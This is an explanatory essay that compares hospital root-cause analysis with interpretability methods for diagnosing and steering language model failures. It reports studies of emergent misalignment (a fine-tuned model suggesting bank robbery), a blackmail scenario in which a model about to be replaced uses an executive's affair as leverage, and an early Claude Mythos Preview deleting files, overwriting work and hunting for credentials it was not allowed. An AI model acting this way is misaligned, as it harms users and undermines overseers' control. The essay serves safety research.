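*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares seven reports from before the change at a large mental health trust with seven from after it. The newer reports involved patients and families more. They also scored higher for quality, at 1.73 out of 2 compared with 1.09, but the scale measures how well a report meets the standards of the new approach, so it favors the newer reports. In the newer reports, 89% of recommendations were in the weakest class, compared with 82% in the older ones. Seven reports of each kind are too few to show a decline, and the newer ones all concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides,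 for which strong fixes may be harder to find. Still, the investigators kept recommending much the same things after adopting a different theory of accidents.

None of these studies shows that either reform reduces recurrence. *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*, by HSSIB, England's national body for investigating patient safety, describes strong support among NHS staff for the English reform, but HSSIB wants more attention to implementation and resources. In January 2026, Couto and Welch were still waiting for the findings of national evaluations, including the Response Study, which was due to run until that May.

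### Four tests for a fix

The ways in which hospital fixes fail suggest four questions to ask about any fix, including a fix to a model:

1. Does it work on cases that nobody used to find it?
2. Does the same failure return (recurrence)?
3. Does the fix cause a new or worse failure elsewhere (displacement)?
4. Does it work better than a sham fix?

The lens protocol was prompted by an accident in which an assistant brought in the wrong lens. It fit that accident but not the next one. Anyone who studies a single incident risks the same mistake, because it is hard to tell which details matter. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting some cases aside for testing. If they have 200 prompts on which a model flatters the user, they can derive a flattery direction from 100 of them and test it on the other 100. This is an easy test, because the two halves will probably be similar. A harder test uses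 new subjects, or failures that share a training history but look different, such as summaries that leave out bad news.

Failures recur a little differently in models than in hospitals. A hospital ward changes even when nobody decides to change it, because staff leave and habits slip. A model's weights stay the same between runs, so a steering fix does not weaken with time alone. The failure returns when something around the fix changes, such as when conversations get longer, users find a new way of asking, or the developer trains the model further. To test for recurrence, an engineer has to make such changes or wait for them.

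Peerally and colleagues warn that measures against one risk can create another, which they call risk migration. PSNet describes a hospital under regulatory pressure to raise its pneumococcal vaccination rate. Staff vaccinated a patient who was taking anticoagulants, and the injection into the muscle caused a hematoma and a longer hospital stay. Anyone who looked only at the vaccination rate would have counted this patient as a success. Similarly, an engineer who measures only flattery will not notice if the steered model has become rude or now disagrees with users who are right.

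Comparison with a sham fix is the hardest of the four tests for a hospital to run. A sham fix resembles the real one in everything except the part that is supposed to have the effect, like a placebo in a drug trial. After a serious incident, staff are more careful for a while, managers pay attention, and an unusually bad period is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Errors could fall for any of these reasons without the recommended change. For steering, the simplest sham is a push of the same size at the same layer in a random direction. This comparison matters because any large push may disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may flatter less only because it does everything less well.

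A random direction suits this purpose because it is almost always nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction. The typical overlap between two random directions of length 1 is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016. A push of strength 4 along the flattery direction changes the flattery reading by 4. The same push in a random direction moves the activation just as far but typically changes the reading by only about 0.06.

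Suppose steering lowers the share of flattering answers from 60% to 20%, while pushes of the same size in random directions lower it to 50% on average. Disturbance alone can then account for 10 of the 40 percentage points, which leaves about 30 for the flattery direction. If the random pushes lowered it to 22%, the flattery direction would account for almost none of the drop. But random directions may be too weak a comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random push may fall mostly along directions that later layers hardly respond to. Steering along the direction of a real but unrelated concept is a stricter comparison.

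### Where steering falls in the hierarchy

Steering looks strong by the main criterion of the action hierarchy. Once engineers build it into the software that runs the model, it acts on every token and nobody has to remember it. In that respect it resembles the tubing connector. A system prompt instruction not to flatter is more like a new hospital policy, because it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

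On the other hand, steering looks like a patch because it acts late and leaves the weights unchanged. But a late fix can still rank as strong in the action hierarchy. The connector does because it makes the wrong connection impossible, even though it does nothing about whatever led the nurse to pick up the wrong tube. Steering usually only makes a flattering answer less likely.

The ranking also fails to transfer because it would put nearly every fix to a model at the same level. Output filters, steering and fine-tuning all work without anyone having to remember them. They differ in how early in the chain of causes they act and how much of the problem they leave in place. The older worker-safety hierarchy is more useful because it ranks removing a hazard above shielding people from it. Steering would count as a shield, and training the model on data that doesn't teach it to flatter would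 count as removal. As in hospitals, this ranking is only a prediction about which fixes will last longer.

Unlike a connector, steering needs people to maintain it. Somebody has to keep it switched on and may have to find the direction again for each new version of the model, because the old direction may no longer fit. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs them without the steering code gets the original behavior.

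### Where the analogy breaks

Engineers can test a model twice under identical conditions except for the treatment, which a hospital cannot do with a patient. They can copy the model, give both copies the same prompt and the same random seed (the number that fixes the random part of word choice), and steer only one. Apart from small numerical noise, any difference between the answers comes from the steering.

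Engineers can also repeat the comparison thousands of times. If a steered model flatters the user on 20% of 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, whereas a hospital may wait two years for a single wrong operation. Engineers can compare the chosen direction with 100 random ones, which takes more computing time but harms nobody, while no hospital would assign random safety policies to 100 wards to test the recommended one.

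But an engineer has to choose which prompts to test, and running 1,000 prompts about business plans will show a lot about how the model handles business plans and perhaps nothing about how it answers a frightened patient. Hospitals do not choose what is wrong with their patients, so a hospital that keeps counting will eventually see cases its investigators never imagined.

AI developers are probably drawn to convenient causes too. An engineer can test a concept direction in minutes, but may have to retrain the model to find out whether human raters' scores taught it to flatter. A company that builds its product on another company's model may never see the training data. Much like a hospital that cannot redesign its suppliers' equipment, it has reason to settle for a cause it can act on.

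A fixed list of concepts limits an investigation, as an accident manual does. Guide Labs, for example, drew up its model's list before any failure happened. If the real cause is missing from the list, an investigator may blame a listed concept that merely tends to be active at the same time. The model's unlabeled channel offers some protection, because a large contribution from it suggests that the labels missed something. A sparse autoencoder learns its concepts without a human list, but engineers still choose its size and training text. These methods also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, so they are likely to miss a cause that takes some other form.

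## How is a concept shown to cause a behavior, and how far back does the proof reach?

Researchers test whether a concept caused a failure, or was only active at the time, by steering the model with it and checking whether the behavior changes. This is slow because they have to generate and grade many answers for each concept, and an SAE can have millions of latents, so they need a shortlist. OpenAI has published two ways to make one.

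### Comparing a model before and after bad training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad answers in narrow subjects. In each of eight domains, from health to car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not misbehave in this way.

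To see what had changed inside, the team used an SAE that they had trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and recorded the average activation of every latent.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen, and kept 1,000 of the 2.1 million.
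3. They steered with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. Adding any of the ten made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the bad copies behave better.
4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it stood for.

The strongest of the ten latents is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's rules) that ask the model to play a character. When the team added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain. They named it the "toxic persona" latent and call latents of this kind persona features because each seems to represent a character with consistent traits. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one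 for sarcastic bad advice.

The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehavior. Adding the toxic persona latent led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas adding a satire latent did produce errors. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior of any fine-tuned copy.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the procedure on four open models, but compared each bad copy with a copy trained on good answers in the same subject instead of with the original model. This cancels out latents that rise only because both copies now talk more about medicine. They picked about 30 latents per model whose labels looked relevant from the 200 that had risen or fallen most in each subject. Only a fifth of those picked produced misalignment when added, and the size of a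 latent's rise did not predict how strongly it steered.

As a control, they also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of most-changed latents. The random latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The effect therefore depended on which latents were steered, even though most of the chosen ones did very little.

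In this study, steering Google's Gemma 3 27B by adding a single "harmful jailbreak persona" latent made 62% of its answers misaligned, while bad fine-tuning produced at most 35% in any of the models. This proves that the latent can cause misalignment, but not that most of the fine-tuning's effect came through it. In two of the models, the latent that was best at causing misalignment could not be used to suppress it reliably in the badly fine-tuned copies.

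Suppression can also overshoot. Suppose the toxic persona reading averages 2 in the original model and 7 in a bad copy. Subtracting 5 restores the original level, and if the misbehavior then stops, the rise was necessary for it. Subtracting 12 gives −5, which neither model would normally have. The misbehavior might then stop because such a strong push away from the toxic persona overrides whatever else is driving it. Wang and colleagues used the strongest push that left the answers mostly coherent, so some of their suppression may have overshot. Fixing the reading at the original model's level would be a cleaner test.

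### Scoring what a latent did

Model comparison needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a second method, which finds candidate latents using only the faulty model. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both bad and good completions (responses). They collect pairs of one bad and one good completion from the same prompt. For each latent, they estimate how much less likely the bad completion would have been if the latent had been at its ordinary level while the model processed the prompt.

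An exact answer would take a separate run of the model for every latent, and their SAE has about two million. Attribution estimates all of them at once with this formula:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

- a is the activation at a middle layer for one token of the prompt.
- ā is the average activation over a large range of prompts.
- d is the latent's direction, with length 1.
- g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The loss is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability, so a likely completion has a low loss. The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number in a.

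The term (a − ā)·d is the amount by which the latent exceeds its ordinary level, and g·d is the change in the loss per unit of movement along d. Resetting the latent to its ordinary level moves the activation by −(a − ā)·d along d, so the loss changes by about −(g·d)((a − ā)·d). If δ is positive, resetting the latent would make the completion less likely, so the latent contributed to it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over all the prompt's tokens.

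The assistant that praises a faulty business plan has an activation of (5, 5), and the average is (2, 1), so a − ā = (3, 4). Suppose the gradient for the flattering completion is (−0.52, 0.14), and the SAE has one latent for flattery and one for sarcasm.

| | Flattery latent | Sarcasm latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction d | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Activity above average, (a − ā)·d | 5 | 0 |
| Change in loss per unit, g·d | −0.2 | −0.5 |
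| Attribution δ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Estimated change in loss if an engineer adds 4 | −0.8 | −2.0 |

Adding 4 units of sarcasm would make the praise about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4), perhaps because sarcastic people also say "what a brilliant plan". Adding 4 units of flattery would make it only about 2.2 times as likely. A steering experiment would therefore rank sarcasm first, even though sarcasm was at its ordinary level on this prompt and so contributed nothing to this answer. Flattery did cause the praise, since resetting it to its ordinary level would make the praise about 2.7 times less likely.

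The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which can hide a real cause. Suppose a later layer responds to flattery like a switch that is fully on at any reading above 4. At a reading of 5, a small change makes no difference, so the gradient and the attribution are both close to zero, even though resetting the latent to 2 would turn the switch off. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this weakness, and they use attribution only to choose candidates, which they then test by steering.

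For each pair, the method subtracts the good completion's attribution from the bad one's. This largely cancels out latents that help the model write any fluent answer. The prompt and its activations are the same for both completions, so only the gradient differs there. The method therefore can't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one run and the good answer on the next, which was due to chance, but it can show which concepts made the bad answer more likely on that prompt.

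### Two faults and one latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faulty models. The first had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI researchers fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The comparison used 35 pairs of completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and steered with each one, subtracting it from the faulty model and adding it to a separate, well-behaved one.

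In both cases, more of these latents changed the behavior, and their average effect was larger, compared with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the faulty and well-behaved models. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that how much a latent's activation rises is a poor guide to its influence.

The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, ranked first by attribution in both models. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either shortlist. It also made the model's answers aggressive and incendiary. The latent promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on long, emotional political arguments.

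The provocative latent may be a common root of different faults in two models. Attribution identified it separately in each model, and a latent can score highly only if its activation on the prompts being studied differs from its ordinary level. It would count as a root cause if correcting it removed both faults permanently.

It may also be only a shared style. Someone who always argues in extremes will tell a user with a strange belief, "You are absolutely right and everyone else is lying." Asked what he would do as ruler of the world, the same person will probably say something alarming. The two faults could have separate origins in training and still share a tone. A language model that grades answers for misalignment may add to the effect by marking down violent rhetoric whatever the answer recommends.

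The style reading seems somewhat more likely, because the 53% and 40% come from adding the latent, and adding it visibly changed the tone. An engineer could test this by holding the latent at its ordinary level in both faulty models and reading their answers. If the second model still endorsed a user's delusion, but in a calm and reasonable tone, the latent would account for the style but not the fault. The engineer could also rewrite the steered answers in neutral language and grade them again. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave the question open and write that the convergence "warrants further attention".

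### When the steering works but the label is wrong

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, statistically tests the natural inference that a vector stands for honesty if adding it makes a model's answers more honest. An SAE can break a steering vector down into latents, as it does an activation. If a vector built to steer toward encryption stands for encryption, the SAE's encryption latent should be one of the vector's largest components.

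Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In every combination of method and layer, the matching latent was among the top 20 components for at most 0.4% of the concepts, or about four of the 950. This was not significantly better than chance. The vectors that changed behavior most were ones Shukla had trained for the purpose, and they were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their own concepts. Vectors from the other methods overlapped with some latents, mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

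The SAE may partly explain the result, since a vector could represent its concept and still fail the test if the SAE splits that concept among several latents or a label is wrong. Shukla also tested only one small model. But the result is a problem for anyone who relies on steering alone, because the vectors' success in changing behavior as intended did not confirm what they represented.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. They studied function vectors, which summarize a task the model has picked up from examples in the prompt, such as naming a word's opposite. These vectors drive the model's performance, but a vector taken from open-ended questions is nearly perpendicular to one taken from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. The models also contain more stable representations of the concepts, which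 Opielka and colleagues conclude are different from the ones that drive performance.

Some directions may not represent a concept in the ordinary sense. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a "correctness" vector by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. When they added it to a small Gemma model on questions about social bias and safety, it favored whichever answer the model already leaned toward, even if that answer was wrong. The vector therefore acted more like confidence in the model's existing answer than like correctness.

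An ordinary test could easily miss this. If a model favors the correct answer on 80 of 100 questions, the vector will push it further toward the correct answer on those 80 and toward the wrong answer on the other 20, so on average the vector will appear to promote correctness. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in probes. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two the model rated more likely. With one model, these probes still picked the correct answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for a baseline that used the average probability of the answer's words. The steering result comes from one small model choosing between fixed answers, so it's unclear how many published concept directions have this flaw.

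The vector may also mix several concepts. A difference of means contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including things the researcher did not intend. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats such differences as combinations of overlapping concepts, which would explain why one vector affects different prompts differently.

Steering with an SAE latent avoids Shukla's problem, since the latent is the direction, but the latent's label can still mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from the company that makes the Claude models, describes two latents that both appear to represent "green". They promote similar words and are active on similar texts, including when a user asks for the color of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second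 latent feeds into later latents about the numerical codes for colors, and suppressing it when a user asks for the code for green changes the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer when suppressed. Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it had only the texts on which each latent was most active. When it also had the words each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting. But 0.457 is close to guessing, and researchers very often label latents from the texts on which they are most active.

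### What calm does to a model

Even when the label is right, the effect can run in an unexpected direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report, describes sessions in which an early version of the model took destructive steps while helping programmers. For example, it deleted files without being asked or overwrote another developer's work. Anthropic's researchers cut off records of these sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times under steering.

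Some of their steering vectors represented emotions, which the researchers derived by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt each emotion. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and the model deliberated less before acting. Adding frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic calls these effects reliable but shows their size only in a chart. It suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it deliberate first.

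In sessions without any steering, positive emotion vectors were on average more active before a destructive step than before a harmless pause for thought in a similar session. This considerably strengthens the causal claim. Steering shows that the emotion can change the behavior, and the unsteered sessions suggest that the emotion was present before destructive steps that occurred without intervention.

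Calm had the opposite effect in a small experiment on blackmail. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied Gemma 3 12B as an AI assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that an executive is having an affair. The assistant used the affair as leverage in 67% of runs. Steering toward calm lowered that rate to 13%, and steering toward desperation raised it to 80%.

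Each condition had 15 to 20 runs. The reported percentages fit 15, which would mean 10 cases of blackmail without steering, 2 under calm and 12 under desperation. At that sample size, the fall under calm is probably real, but the rise under desperation could easily be chance. The experiment did not compare these results with random pushes of the same size. It did make that comparison at twice the strength, where calm eliminated the blackmail and left 73% of the answers coherent, while four random pushes reduced the model to nonsense every time.

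The same experiment shows that a direction can predict a behavior without controlling it. A probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning could partly predict whether a run would end in blackmail. Given one run that did and one that didn't, it would pick the blackmail run about 74% of the time. But subtracting the probe's "decision" direction barely changed the blackmail rate. Projecting it out of every layer brought the rate down to 0%, but the model's answers were gibberish. Oddly, the decision direction is about 75% aligned with the desperation direction. The experiment steered the two at different layers and strengths, so their different effects may come from how they were applied and not from what they mean.

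Desperation can also produce blackmail in Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's notes. The model normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several latents that looked like desperation, only one made it blackmail. That latent connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others connected to later latents about merely discussing it.

Calm made one model more destructive in programming sessions and another less likely to blackmail. These findings don't contradict each other, because the models and the vectors differ. But an engineer who concluded from the blackmail experiment that models should be kept calm might make a programming assistant more dangerous.

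In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, while another latent, for "unsafe and risky code", was active. When researchers subtracted the latent, the model stopped searching and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding the latent also stopped the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. An investigator who tried only one of these interventions would see the latent as either a cause of the misbehavior (from subtraction) or a safeguard against it (from addition). Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the forbidden act and the idea that the act is wrong.

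For the same reason, a concept that is active during a failure may be part of the model's recognition of the failure and have little to do with why the model acted as it did. In Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic still found internal signs of awareness during some reckless actions. Those signals may help catch the behavior, but suppressing them would not necessarily prevent it.

### How far back the evidence goes

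A careful steering experiment shows that changing a model's activations by a certain amount, along one direction at one layer, alters how often the model produces a behavior on the tested prompts. If the researcher also holds the concept at its ordinary level and the behavior disappears, the concept was necessary for the behavior on those prompts. Neither result explains why training produced the concept or why it became associated with those prompts and not others.

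Comparing models traces a behavior one step further back than attribution does, to the training data. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same questions, one with correct answers and one with wrong answers, so the wrong answers must have strengthened the toxic persona. When attribution is applied to a single model, the concept is already active, and there is no second model to show what strengthened it.

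Wang and colleagues also suggest why wrong answers have this effect. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the wrong answers more likely. Because villains give bad advice, strengthening the villain character reduces the error on the training examples, but it also makes the model answer unrelated questions as a villain would, such as questions about bank robbery. Under this account, emergent misalignment is a side effect of the model already having a character that fits the data.

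Several observations support the account. The team also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no bad answers to copy. These models became broadly misaligned, which would be surprising if training had to create a bad character from nothing. In their written reasoning, some mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. In the GPT-4o experiments, the toxic persona latent became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard test detected any misalignment.

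But all of this is also consistent with other explanations of how the behavior arose. A model trained on wrong car advice could have just become ignorant about cars, and the account only loosely explains why it became wicked instead. A direct test would be to remove the villains from the pretraining text, retrain the model and repeat the fine-tuning on wrong advice. Without that test, researchers can still trace a behavior to training examples, which is a different kind of investigation from steering.

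Wang and colleagues also point out that theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehavior, had prompts that reliably produced it, and used brief, narrow fine-tuning, so the misaligned character was likely to be among the largest changes. Developers normally train a commercial model for much longer and on many kinds of tasks at once. When Anthropic tried to explain how such training had changed the misbehavior of Mythos Preview, it found that the effect of steering with a given latent often changed during training. A latent might have become more active while its effect also changed, so a causal result from one stage of training may not apply to the next.

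## If the model holds the right concept, can steering correct the error?

Guide Labs' post *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) makes one of the strongest claims that changing a model's concepts can repair it. The company traced harmful outputs of its concept bottleneck model, Steerling-8B, to concepts and similar training text, then changed the concepts while the model ran. On prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation, this cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29% without further training. Guide Labs reports that this reduced harmful answers more than fine-tuning a Llama model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples did.

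### Suppressing concepts and copying a refusal

One of the company's two methods suppresses the concepts that the audit found. In its technical paper on Steerling-8B, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company explains that suppression has two parts. The software pushes the activation away from the concept's direction at many layers, and it also lowers the final score of every word that the concept promotes:

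new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here a is the amount the concept adds to the word's score, and s is the strength of the suppression. Taking the maximum leaves a word's score unchanged if the concept already lowers it. When the team subtracted a publishing concept without taking the maximum, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

The other method is to record which concepts are active in the refusal "I cannot help with that" and impose the same pattern on a harmful prompt. When a user asked which household materials could make an explosive device, the unsteered model listed some, but the steered model refused.

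Copying doesn't use the audit's findings, and it is closer to an output filter with a stock reply than to correcting a cause. The copied pattern produces the same refusal whichever concept drove the harmful answer, and it leaves in place whatever connects the question to the list of materials. If an engineer applied it to every prompt, the model would presumably refuse to give a cake recipe too, so somebody still has to decide which prompts are harmful.

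Suppression is a more serious attempt at correction, but it is unclear how much it achieves by itself. Guide Labs says in one place that the two methods combined caused the fall to 29%, and in another it credits each of them. The post gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts and no comparison with random concepts. Steerling-8B was also a base model that nobody had yet trained to refuse, so it had a lot of room to improve. The training passages the audit retrieves do not establish where a behavior came from, since the company's technical paper describes the retrieval as a proxy for influence and not a causal account.

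### A test on patient messages

A refusal is an easy target for steering because the same sentence is an acceptable answer to every harmful prompt. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the right answer depends on the case. The model reads a message about a patient and decides whether it contains a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and what to do about it. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, 132 of which contained a hazard. The other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, and 12 of those contained a hazard. Three physicians settled the correct labels.

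Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, caught 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated dangerous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. This means that, given one message of each kind, the probe would score the dangerous one higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model knows about the hazards but fails to act on what it knows. They tried to close this gap in four ways:

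- In Steerling-8B, they picked the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set them to fixed values between 0 and 1.
- In Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and held the 20 latents most associated with hazards at the level typical of caught hazards, or at twice that level.
- At Qwen's layer 22, they added the average activation on caught hazards minus the average on missed ones. They call this activation patching.
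- At layer 23, they did almost the same thing with what they call a truthfulness separator vector.

The vector at layer 23 corrected 19 missed hazards and broke 4 correct detections, for a net gain of 15. This raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 of 144, or from 45% to 56%. The Steerling-8B rows below cover only the physician's messages.

| Method | Misses corrected | Correct answers broken | Net gain | Hazards caught |
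|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | 47 → 39 of 132 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to a high level seen in caught cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 | 47 → 42 of 132 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 | 47 → 44 of 132 |
| Qwen, SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 65 → 65 of 144 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | 65 → 76 of 144 |
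| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | 65 → 80 of 144 |

Steering Steerling-8B did more harm than good, and steering with hazard concepts worked no better than steering with random ones (p = 0.84). Even the best method left 60 of Qwen's 79 misses uncorrected.

### How far to trust the triage results

Basu and colleagues report that zeroing the hazard concepts was their best fixed setting for Steerling-8B. This is odd if those concepts stand for danger, because turning them off should make the model miss more hazards. The change was also tiny, since the concepts' average activity was about 0.05 whether the model caught the hazard or missed it. It is hard to see how so small a change could break more than half of the correct answers.

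Chance is a more likely explanation. The team generated the baseline answers at temperature 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in word choice, and a small change early in an answer can change the rest of it. If the model had a 36% chance of catching any given hazard on each run, running it again would "correct" about 30 of the 85 misses and "break" about 30 of the 47 correct answers. Steering with random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29.

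This makes the Steerling-8B result a weak test of steering, but it points to a problem with the diagnosis. The concept layer hardly distinguished hazards the model caught from those it missed, so an engineer auditing a miss would have found no obvious danger concept to amplify. The team also overrode the concept values directly. The steering method in Guide Labs' technical paper instead pushes the activations at many layers, and it might have worked better.

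The SAE was poor. The team trained it on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 latents. An average token activated 1,455 latents, though an SAE is meant to activate only a few. Still, it is strange that steering changed nothing, because rebuilding activations through a rough SAE, with 20 latents at twice their usual level, ought to alter at least a few answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but a bug that kept the change from reaching the model would produce the same result.

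The separator vector's net gain of 15 is probably not luck. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength, but at half that strength the vector gained 10 hazards and a random direction lost 6. However, they built and tested the vector on the same 144 hazards, so we don't know whether it works on new cases. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless messages, so a model that told every patient to call an ambulance would correct all 79 misses without adding any errors to the counts.

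The grading is also a problem. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted a miss if it found none, but the models often advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider instead. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's baseline rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of its recorded misses may have been grading errors. Basu and colleagues argue that this affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But if steering only changed "contact the provider" to "call your doctor", the program would have counted a correction.

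The probe's 98.2% AUROC is weaker evidence that Qwen knew about the hazards than it seems. Most of the hazards were in the physician's messages and most of the harmless messages came from real patients, so a probe that recognized only the source would reach about 83%. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text. It may have detected words associated with danger rather than any conclusion the model had reached about the patient.

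### Reasoning errors that the model usually avoids

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, starts from better evidence that the model can find the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, writing out its reasoning. If at least six of a question's ten answers were correct, Liu labeled the wrong ones "overthinking". A probe told overthinking from correct reasoning with 81.5% accuracy.

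Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 new questions. They included differences of means, probe directions, combinations of several directions, and steering at one, three or five layers. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a direction specific to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

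The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. Liu also checked the software by using it to steer refusals, which other researchers had already done successfully. On 50 borderline requests, the model refused 4 without steering and up to 9 with it. The effect is modest, but the model refused seven requests more often when steered toward refusal than when steered away from it, and refused none less often (p = 0.008). The triage study had no such check for its SAE.

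Projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while projecting out ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The overthinking direction does affect the model's answers, then, but removing it makes them worse overall. Liu suggests that it overlaps with what the model needs in order to reason, which would help explain the failure. About 88% of its squared length lies along the direction shared by all types of error. In two dimensions, if the shared direction were (1, 0), the overthinking direction would be about (0.94, 0.34), since 0.94² is about 0.88. Steering along the overthinking direction therefore mostly changes the shared component.

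For refusal, the same overlap is only about 0.1%, and Liu proposes that a low overlap may predict which behaviors steering can change. This is doubtful as a general rule, because almost any random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions overlaps even less, and random directions do not control refusal.

Liu's other explanation is more convincing. A model's first word settles whether it refuses, so steering that one choice can be enough. But a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and constant steering in one direction is unlikely to correct the particular step that went wrong.

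Other methods recovered some of the right answers. When Liu took the most common of ten answers to each question, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. A probe for correctness also helped identify which answers to trust. When Liu withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher than on all the answers.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives a geometric reason why a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for changing it. A probe has to separate two groups of activations, so it relies on the numbers that vary least within each group.

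Suppose a model's activations for flattering and plain answers consist of two numbers, which differ on average by (3, 4). The numbers vary independently, with variances of 1 and 16. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (3, 0.25), so the noisier second number gets little weight. If the numbers are normally distributed, this probe's AUROC would be about 99%, compared with 86% for the difference of means. But if later layers use both numbers to produce flattery, steering along (3, 0.25) barely changes the second one.

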